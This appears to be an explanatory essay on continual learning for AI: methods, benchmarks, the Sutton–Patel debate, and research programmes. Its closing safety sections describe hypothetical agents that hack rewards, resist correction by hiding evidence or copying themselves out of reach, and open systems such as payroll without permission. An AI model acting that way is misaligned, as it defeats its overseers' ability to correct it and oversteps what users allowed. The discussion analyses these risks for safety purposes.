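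Reinforcement learning needs a reward, which many tasks don't have. Shenfeld and colleagues suggested a method that doesn't need one in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026). One copy of the model has a demonstration in its prompt, and a second copy attempts the task without it. Training then moves the second copy's probabilities on its own attempts towards the first copy's. In their experiments, a single model learned several skills in turn this way without getting worse at the earlier ones. The method moves what a model has learned in context into its weights, which is close to what McClelland and colleagues think the hippocampus does for the neocortex. It only works if the first copy can learn from the demonstration, so it wouldn't help in Byrnes's linear algebra example.

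In Google's Nested Learning, different parts of a network update at different rates. The fast parts adapt to the immediate input, while the slow parts change little, so they keep older knowledge. Nested Learning builds on Google's earlier Titans design, in which a small memory module changes its own weights when the input is surprising. According to IBM, a test model called Hope predicted text better than a standard transformer and outperformed several competing models at finding a fact hidden in a long text.

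Hope had at most 1.3 billion weights, and the largest *K2-Horizon* model is nearly 300 times as big. Google didn't test whether Hope could pick up new skills in realistic settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". Ali Behrouz, the lead researcher, said he doubted that the work was enough for continual learning.

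The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that continual learning through weight updates may be closer than most people assume. The published results support this for adding facts and a handful of skills. They provide little evidence about a system that learns for years, because none of the experiments lasted that long.

### Agents on a run of related tasks

To test whether current systems improve with experience, one has to separate learning from ability. A strong model may do well on the fortieth task simply because it would have done well on it anyway. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore ran each system twice, once with its experience of earlier tasks and once without. They calculated

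gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

If a system averages 0.2 without experience and 0.4 with it, and the maximum is 1, the gain is 0.2/0.8 = 25%.

In one of the six domains, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews whose tables have obscure names. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The agent can make up to 15 queries per question and scores more for using fewer, so it benefits from remembering how the database works. Halfway through, the tables are renamed, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

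The results below are for the two models that the researchers tried with several kinds of memory.

| How the system kept its experience | Gain with GPT-5.4 | Gain with Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Full history in the input | 20.1% | 25.4% |
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories | 20.2% | Not tested |
| Coding agent that condenses long histories (Codex or Claude Code) | 14.6% | 23.9% |
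| ACE, which keeps a playbook of lessons | 8.6% | Not tested |
| Notes the model writes for itself | 7.8% | 18.2% |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. It did work better than the notes and the playbook, but Mem0 matched it with GPT-5.4, and the margins of error are wide (about 9 points either way for GPT-5.4 with its full history). Notes can hurt because a model that writes down a wrong conclusion early may keep relying on it after feedback has shown it to be wrong.

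The best gain was a quarter of what was possible, and most of it came from a few domains. In poker, software work and disease studies, the best system did about as well without its experience as with it. The benchmark has no scores for people, so we can't tell from it how much of the remaining three-quarters a human expert would get. All the systems had fixed weights, so we also don't know whether methods like sparse updates would do better.

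Other benchmarks vary how tasks relate to each other. *ContinualSkillBench* uses five sets of 100 linked tasks and finds that doing them in order usually helps, though how much varies greatly between models and subjects. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier benchmarks for mostly testing whether a system can find facts in long conversations or documents. According to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), their alternative uses controlled sequences of coding, research and reasoning tasks to test whether an agent can combine what it learned in earlier tasks. It also tests whether irrelevant experience interferes, as it did for Holton's lumpers.

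*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests something closer to a real job. Professionals wrote 120 tasks, each with five levels. Later levels build on earlier ones, and an agent has to pass each level to reach the next. With one chance to revise its work after feedback, the best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all levels and finished all five levels in 23.3% of tasks.

These scores are hard to interpret without a comparison like Asawa and colleagues', although they look like a failure to learn. An agent that learns nothing and has a 75% chance of passing any level it reaches would finish all five levels in 0.75⁵, or about 24%, of tasks. Since each failure locks the later levels, it would pass about 46% of levels overall. The best system's results are almost the same, so they could come from steady competence with no learning, or from learning that just kept pace with harder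 levels.

### Released systems in late 2026

In October 2026, the leading agents still learned mainly by saving text. *Continual Learning Exam* tested 17 combinations of model and software, all with fixed weights. It describes Claude Cowork and Codex as relying on built-in procedures to store memories and reusable skills. A programmer's blog post, *SWE-Bench-CL and the Continual Learning Gap* (2026), explains how this works in Codex. The programmer maintains a file of instructions about the project, and the software adds memories and deletes old ones. When a session gets too long, the model summarises it and continues from the summary.

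Engram, a start-up co-founded by Jessy Lin, says on its website that its "models are always training", according to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. This is the company's description of its aims, and it doesn't show how well the models keep what they learn.

A narrower example already existed in 2025, when Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, described how it trains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The model is rewarded when users accept a suggestion and penalised when they reject one, and the company can release an updated version within hours. A programmer who rejects a bad suggestion in the morning may get better ones the next day. So may everyone else who uses the editor, because the update goes into one shared set of weights, and the model won't have learned anything about that programmer in particular.

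## What follows for the design of AI learning systems?

Cursor's editor improves with use because engineers first trained a model on text and code that people wrote, then chose which user reactions would count as rewards. Many developers hope to build far more capable systems in the same order, with imitation first and rewards second. Sutton thinks this order is wrong, and other researchers want machines to take over choices that engineers now make, such as what to learn next. Four research programmes each copy a different part of human learning: culture, lifelong experience, switching between watching and doing, or choosing one's own goals.

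### Keep the language model and add experience

In his reply to Sutton, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (October 2025), Patel concedes that models learn nothing while they work for users, and that people design even the environments in which models train with rewards. But he thinks a language model is a good place to start. He argues that people take their language, laws and technology from earlier generations before they add anything, and that pretraining gives a network a similar inheritance. He borrows Sutskever's comparison of human text to fossil fuel. Both are limited, but Patel argues that economies could not have moved from water wheels to solar panels without fossil fuel.

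Learning from reward depends on the network's starting point. Suppose a task has one correct answer, 20 tokens long. A network that picks at random from *K2-Horizon*'s list of 250,624 tokens will find it about once in 10¹⁰⁸ attempts, so it will practically never earn a reward to learn from. A pretrained network that gives each correct token a probability of 0.9 will get the whole answer right 12% of the time, and eight attempts will include a success about 65% of the time. Real tasks usually have many correct answers, but not enough to make random guessing workable.

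Patel also describes next-token prediction as reinforcement learning with episodes one token long. This is partly right. Suppose a network earns 1 for producing the writer's actual next token and 0 for any other. If it gives that token a probability p, its average update is

p · ∇ ln p,

while pretraining uses ∇ ln p. The direction is the same, but when p is 0.001 the reward learner moves only a thousandth as far on average. Pretraining supplies the right token even when the network would almost never have tried it. That makes pretraining useful as a first stage, but it also makes it more different from reward learning than Patel suggests.

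Sutton told Patel that a language model's knowledge can't count as a starting belief, because text doesn't define the right thing to say, so there is nothing for such a belief to be right or wrong about. Patel answers that this hardly matters if the knowledge helps a model succeed on tests that do have right answers. Developers have used rewards to train language models that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and that write working applications, so Patel has the better argument for mathematics and code. Sutton thinks mathematics is a special case, because a system can compute the consequences of assumptions but has to discover how the world responds to its actions.

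Both men cite the history of Go. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master. Master learned in the same way but had started from human games and used some hand-made features. The human material may have held Master back a little, but it had still won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals. Learning from scratch is also unusually practical in Go because a program can lose millions of games to itself without harming anyone, which is not possible when learning to run a company.

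This programme still needs a way for a model to learn on the job. Patel suggests giving the model a tool to fine-tune itself. It might read a client's files, choose some to train on, and earn a reward if it later solved a problem too big for its prompt. Through these rewards, it would learn how to teach itself. Patel says he doesn't know how well this would work, and researchers have told him that training on everything a model observes works poorly.

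The programme depends on Amodei's prediction about generalisation, which developers can test. If they added thousands of environments and still had to pay experts for as many examples per skill, that would be strong evidence against the prediction. Patel expects that if language models lead to human-level AI, the systems those models go on to design will follow Sutton's ideas.

### Learn from experience from the start

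David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, set out the alternative with Sutton in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). Their agents would learn from one long stream of experience rather than from short conversations, and would act on the world directly as well as through dialogue. They would plan by predicting what will happen as well as by reasoning in human terms. Their rewards would come from the consequences of their actions. An agent that wrote a cake recipe, for example, would be rewarded according to what people who ate the cake reported, rather than a rater's opinion of the recipe.

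Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. But AlphaProof also supports Patel's view, because it began with human proofs.

Sutton's own design is called OaK, short for options and knowledge. An option is a way of behaving and a rule for when to stop, such as walking until reaching the door. *The OaK Architecture* (2025), from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), describes an agent in which every part keeps learning and which keeps creating its own abstractions. A kitchen robot might do this in five steps.

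1. It constructs a feature, such as whether the tap is running.
2. It sets itself the task of making the tap run.
3. It learns an option that does so.
4. It learns a model of what the option leads to, for example that a cup under the tap fills up.
5. It uses this model to plan, perhaps to make tea.

Planning with options is much easier than planning with single movements. With ten possible movements at each of 30 steps, there are 10³⁰ sequences to consider. If the robot can reach the same result with three options in a row, each chosen from ten, there are only 1,000.

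OaK also gives every weight its own step size, which the agent adjusts as it learns. Sutton published an early version of this idea, called IDBD, in 1992. In simplified form,

new step size = old step size × e^(θ × current correction × recent corrections),

where θ is a small constant. If the exponent is 0.2, a step size of 0.1 grows to 0.122. If it is −0.2, the step size shrinks to 0.082. Repeated corrections in one direction suggest that a weight is changing too slowly, while corrections that keep reversing suggest that it is chasing noise. Sutton told Patel that nothing in gradient descent makes a network generalise well and that researchers arrange this by hand. Learned step sizes are part of his attempt to automate it.

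In July 2026 Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, their long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. At two bytes each, the weights would take up 16 trillion bits. Reading a bit from memory in current AI chips takes very roughly 4 picojoules, so reading every weight once would take about 64 joules, or more than three seconds at 20 watts. To react in real time, the agent would have to use only a small part of its network at any moment, or run on very different hardware. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reports that Oak Lab has an algorithm called NetworkIDBD that learns without stored data.

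The founders' main argument, which they call the big world hypothesis, is that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's approximations will always need updating. For example, an employee becomes useful by learning what her own clients like, which nobody could have included in her training. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they therefore consider synthetic data "a big mistake". This is a strong argument for learning after release, but it doesn't show that the learner should begin without human text. Sutton sounded less certain about that in a lecture reported by The Tech (2026), where he said we will have to see whether another approach supersedes language models.

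Sutton also says that the ideas behind continual backpropagation make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", although the published algorithm doesn't protect old skills. Giving each weight its own step size protects old knowledge only while new training doesn't conflict with it. In the two-weight network, every training step on the second task lowers w₁, so its step size would grow and the network would forget the first task sooner. A cure would need an additional method, such as replay.

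An agent that starts with random weights and learns only from experience also lacks what evolution gives animals, including the squirrel in Sutton's example. If such agents needed impractical amounts of experience to learn ordinary language or office work, while pretrained agents learned the same tasks quickly, the case for starting without pretraining would be weak, even if continual learning proved essential.

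### A child, a toy and a controller

Dupoux and colleagues propose combining a System A that learns by observing and predicting with a System B that learns by acting. A System M decides when to use each. They argue that engineers currently do System M's job. Engineers decide that a language model will first learn to predict text and then train with rewards, and they pick the data for both stages.

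System M monitors three kinds of signal. The first kind concerns the learner's knowledge and includes its prediction errors. The second consists of things that evolution has made important, such as a face looking straight at the learner. The third comes from the body and includes tiredness. A made-up example shows how System M might respond when a child gets a box with a knob.

| What happens | Signal | What System M does |
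|---|---|---|
| The child picks up the box | System A predicts badly what it will do | Lets System B try things and sends the results to System A |
| She shakes and presses it, but nothing happens | Her predictions have stopped improving | Stops the exploration |
| Another child turns the knob and a duck pops up | A face and a surprising event | Directs her attention to the other child, so that System A learns the sequence |
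| She reaches for the knob | System A now predicts that turning it brings out the duck | Gives System B the duck as a goal and System A's predictions as a guide |
| Her father looks at her and says "the other way" | Direct gaze from someone she trusts | Makes her learn more from his words |
| She falls asleep | Low energy | Shuts off her senses and movements and replays the episode to Systems A and B |

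The fourth row omits the correspondence problem, which arises because System A has only seen somebody else's hand turn the knob. Dupoux and colleagues think System A could learn to solve this by combining what it has seen of others with what it has seen of the child's own play. Many roboticists avoid the problem by having a person steer the robot. This records the motor commands directly but limits how many skills a robot can acquire.

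In this proposal, System M's rules stay fixed for life. Dupoux and colleagues accept that this may seem extreme, since people learn new ways of learning at school, but answer that a fixed controller could still support advanced kinds of learning, for example by directing attention to speech or letting the learner practise in imagination.

Researchers have built parts of the design. Programs such as MuZero and Dreamer combine a learned model of their surroundings with planning, and some reinforcement learning programs replay the experiences they predicted least accurately. Nobody has put the parts together under a single controller, and Dupoux and colleagues call their design a blueprint. Building it is also difficult because the three systems depend on one another. System A needs data from System B's actions, System B needs System A's predictions, and System M needs sensible signals from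 both before it can direct either.

The proposed solution is to simulate evolution. A set of numbers, acting as genes, would specify System M and the starting state of the other two systems. The agent would live and learn in a simulated world, and a fitness function would score its whole life. The simulation would then adjust the genes and start again. People would write only the fitness function and the worlds, which would become more varied and less predictable as the agents evolved.

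The computation required is daunting, because a whole life provides only one data point and Dupoux and colleagues expect to need millions of lives. A life of one simulated year, run a thousand times faster than real time, would take about nine hours, so a million of them would keep 1,000 simulators busy for a year. The researchers think autonomous learners with a broad range are probably decades away.

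They propose testing the complete system against people by counting how many attempts each needs to learn a new video game, or how many hours of speech each needs to learn a language. A useful control would replace System M, the controller, with a timetable an engineer set in advance. If the system learned just as fast, it wouldn't need System M. A language model that learned when to read, practise or ask for help could also make a separate controller unnecessary.

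### Agents that choose their own goals

Cédric Colas, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues design agents that set their own goals, as children do. They call these agents autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "goal". In *CURIOUS* (2019), a simulated robot arm could practise several kinds of goal. It estimated how often it succeeded at each kind and practised most the kinds where its success rate was changing fastest.

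Suppose the arm spreads 20% of its practice evenly over four kinds of goal and divides the rest in proportion to how much its success rate on each has changed. With invented success rates, its practice might look like this:

| Goal | Earlier success | Recent success | Share of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch a point | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5% |
| Push a cube | 0.4 | 0.7 | 65% |
| Stack two cubes | 0.1 | 0.2 | 25% |
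| Move a cube it can't reach | 0 | 0 | 5% |

If the arm later begins to forget how to touch a point and its success falls to 0.8, the size of that change makes it practise the point again. *CURIOUS* reports that its agents moved from easier to harder goals, returned to skills they were losing, and coped with impossible goals and changes to their bodies.

The researchers had still specified the kinds of goal in advance, whereas a child can invent new kinds. In *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (2023), Colas and colleagues used a language model to propose goals in a text-based kitchen, describe what the agent had achieved, and judge whether it had succeeded. The agent learned many skills without hand-written goals or rewards. This links the fourth programme to the first, because the agent's goals now come from human text.

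An agent with a long list of goals can't practise each one often enough to measure its progress. *MAGELLAN* (2025), from Oudeyer's group, has a language-model agent predict its progress on a goal from its progress on similar ones. For example, an agent that is improving at feeding one animal can predict that it would improve at feeding another. In a simulated world whose goals changed over time, this was the only method tested that let the agent master all of them.

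These worlds are small, and Dupoux and colleagues note that curiosity rewards have had limited use in real robots. The case for the programme would be weak if agents that picked goals at random learned as much in larger worlds. The programme would also be less useful if agents mastered thousands of goals without getting better at the tasks people want done.

### Do machines need to learn like people?

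Patel suggests that training on examples may be to human cultural learning as planes are to birds. Both planes and birds need air to flow over their wings, but planes don't flap theirs. An engineer who wants to copy human learning has to find out which of its features make it effective. An 18-year childhood is probably not one of them, but testing beliefs against the world is a good candidate, because skills can accumulate when learners keep what passes a test.

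Sutton points out that a digital agent could learn about the world once and pass the result to its copies, whereas every child has to start from the beginning. He thinks copying knowledge this way would save far more effort than learning from people does. If 1,000 copies each spent a week on a different client's business and could share everything they learned, each would gain about 19 years of experience.

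Copies that had learned separately for years might be too different to share knowledge by merging. The five specialists that *K2-Horizon*'s developers merged had a recent common ancestor, and the merged model still needed further training. Sutton also warns that knowledge from another agent could contain a virus or a hidden goal, and that you could "lose your mind this way".

Some systems already beat people without learning as people do. Go programs play more games than anyone could in a lifetime, which is no drawback when games are so easy to generate. Human learning is a better model for work where examples are scarce and mistakes have serious consequences. Dupoux and colleagues don't want to reproduce everything about living things, but they also hope to use such machines to study how children learn, which requires the machines to learn in a similar way.

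Dupoux and colleagues warn that people may trust a machine too much, or become attached to it, because it behaves and develops like a person. They also raise the question of whether such a machine could have moral status. If a robot learned what to avoid from a damage signal that worked much as pain does in animals, its designers would have to ask whether it could suffer, and nobody knows how to settle that question.

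### Testing a system that keeps changing

If a model's weights are fixed, its developer can test it before release and know that customers will get the same model. If 3,000 independent trials produce no dangerous failure, the developer can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 in situations like those tested. This bound no longer strictly applies once the weights change.

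Small risks also add up. Suppose a system updates itself every night, and each update has a 0.1% chance of introducing a serious fault. Over a year, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999³⁶⁵ = 31%.

Even if an agent's weights are fixed, a year of stored notes may make it act quite differently from when it passed its tests. An inspector can read those notes and delete a bad one, whereas nobody can yet read most of what a weight update has changed.

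A compromise is to let a copy of the system learn, test the copy, and release it only if it passes. This works well if everyone shares one set of weights, as Cursor's users do. It gets expensive if 1,000 companies each have an agent that learns from its own staff, and it wouldn't suit an agent meant to learn from moment to moment, which would have to wait for a test before using what it had learned. Dupoux and colleagues suggest auditing System M, the controller, and keeping the power to intervene in it. A fixed controller would be easier to check than a changing one, but checking it wouldn't show what Systems A and B had learned since.

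The ability to learn can also make a system safer. A continual learner could stop making a mistake after the first complaint, whereas a frozen model will repeat it for every user until the next version. Byrnes, who worries about continual learners, agrees that an agent that keeps learning soon gets feedback about unfamiliar situations, except that this feedback comes too late when an action can't be undone.

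### A reward that nobody knows how to write

An agent that learns mainly from reward will pursue whatever its rewards have reinforced. Silver and Sutton propose using human feedback to adjust the reward. If a user asks an agent to improve her fitness, for example, a neural network might compute a reward from her heart rate, sleep and daily steps. She would occasionally report how satisfied she was, and the network would adjust how much each measure counts, so a little feedback could guide a lot of learning.

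Suppose the agent earns most of its reward from steps and finds that its user's watch counts more of them when the dog wears it. When she notices and complains, the network reduces the reward for steps. Developers already deal with reward hacking in this way, by finding the fault, changing the reward and trying again.

In a 2025 reply, Byrnes argued that this cycle will eventually fail because an agent that is good enough at planning will treat a correction as an obstacle to its current aim. It might hide the evidence, influence what the user reports, or copy itself somewhere she can't reach. Adjusting the mixture doesn't help if a very capable agent would be dangerous pursuing any of the available mixtures. For example, a reward for heart rate, sleep and steps doesn't measure whether the user *wants* to exercise, so the agent could score well by forcing her to.

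The blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward* makes a more basic complaint, that Silver and Sutton don't explain which observations should become rewards or which should take priority when two conflict. Byrnes had to guess at details of the proposal for the same reason, so his criticism might not apply to a better version, though someone would have to write that version down before anyone could rely on it.

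Silver and Sutton offer two reassurances. The first is that people could correct a bad reward at the first signs of concern, before it did much harm. This assumes that people notice the problem and that the agent lets them fix it, which Byrnes doubts. The second is that learning from the physical world takes time, since even a drug designed by AI would need trials. This point is much weaker for software, where an agent can act thousands of times before anyone looks.

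Rewarding the agent only for results within the next hour would give it less reason to plan against its users, but Byrnes thinks this would also remove the long-term planning that makes such agents attractive. He believes a safe reward function probably exists, because some capable people are kind, and he studies human social instincts in the hope of finding it. He says neither he nor anyone else has a plan that works.

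Simulated evolution doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody has to write the fitness function. Dupoux and colleagues point out that the inner signals evolution gave animals can lead to addiction or self-harm. Agents that evolved in a simulator could acquire similar signals, which might work well in the simulator but badly in a real home.

Language models have some protection here. Byrnes thinks a model that behaves kindly has probably learned to do so from human text, whereas an agent trained from scratch on rewards for fitness or profit would lack that source. Such an agent could learn that people dislike being deceived but treat this only as a fact to use in its plans. This protection is an advantage of the first programme, but it may weaken as developers rely more on rewards.

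Imitation also passes on human faults. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested language models on 817 questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. The best model answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, because they were better at predicting what people write, including the mistakes. Developers have since trained models to do better on such questions, but the text they learn from also contains flattery, prejudice and fraud. Testers know these faults well and can look for them, but they have less idea what to look for in an agent whose motives came from an unfamiliar reward.

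### Curiosity without permission

An agent rewarded for learning progress may act where nobody asked it to. Suppose a company tells such an agent to tidy a shared folder. The agent will learn more from an unfamiliar payroll system than from another hundred invoices, so it may open the payroll system, because the reward for learning doesn't depend on whether it has permission to look.

A reward for empowerment, which rewards an agent for having many possible actions, could be worse. It directly rewards acquiring power, even if the designer only wanted a playful robot, because passwords, money and administrator rights increase an agent's options just as unlocking doors does.

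A reward for learning progress is less troubling in this respect, because it fades once the agent has mastered something. Designers can also let an agent explore freely in a simulator and switch off the curiosity reward before release. But switching it off would lose some of the benefit of continual learning, since the big world hypothesis implies that much of what an agent needs to learn won't be in the simulator.

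A more practical limit is to let the agent choose its goals only within places and actions that people have approved, as parents move the bleach before letting a toddler explore a room. This becomes harder as the agent grows more capable, because it may be able to reach hazards that people overlooked.
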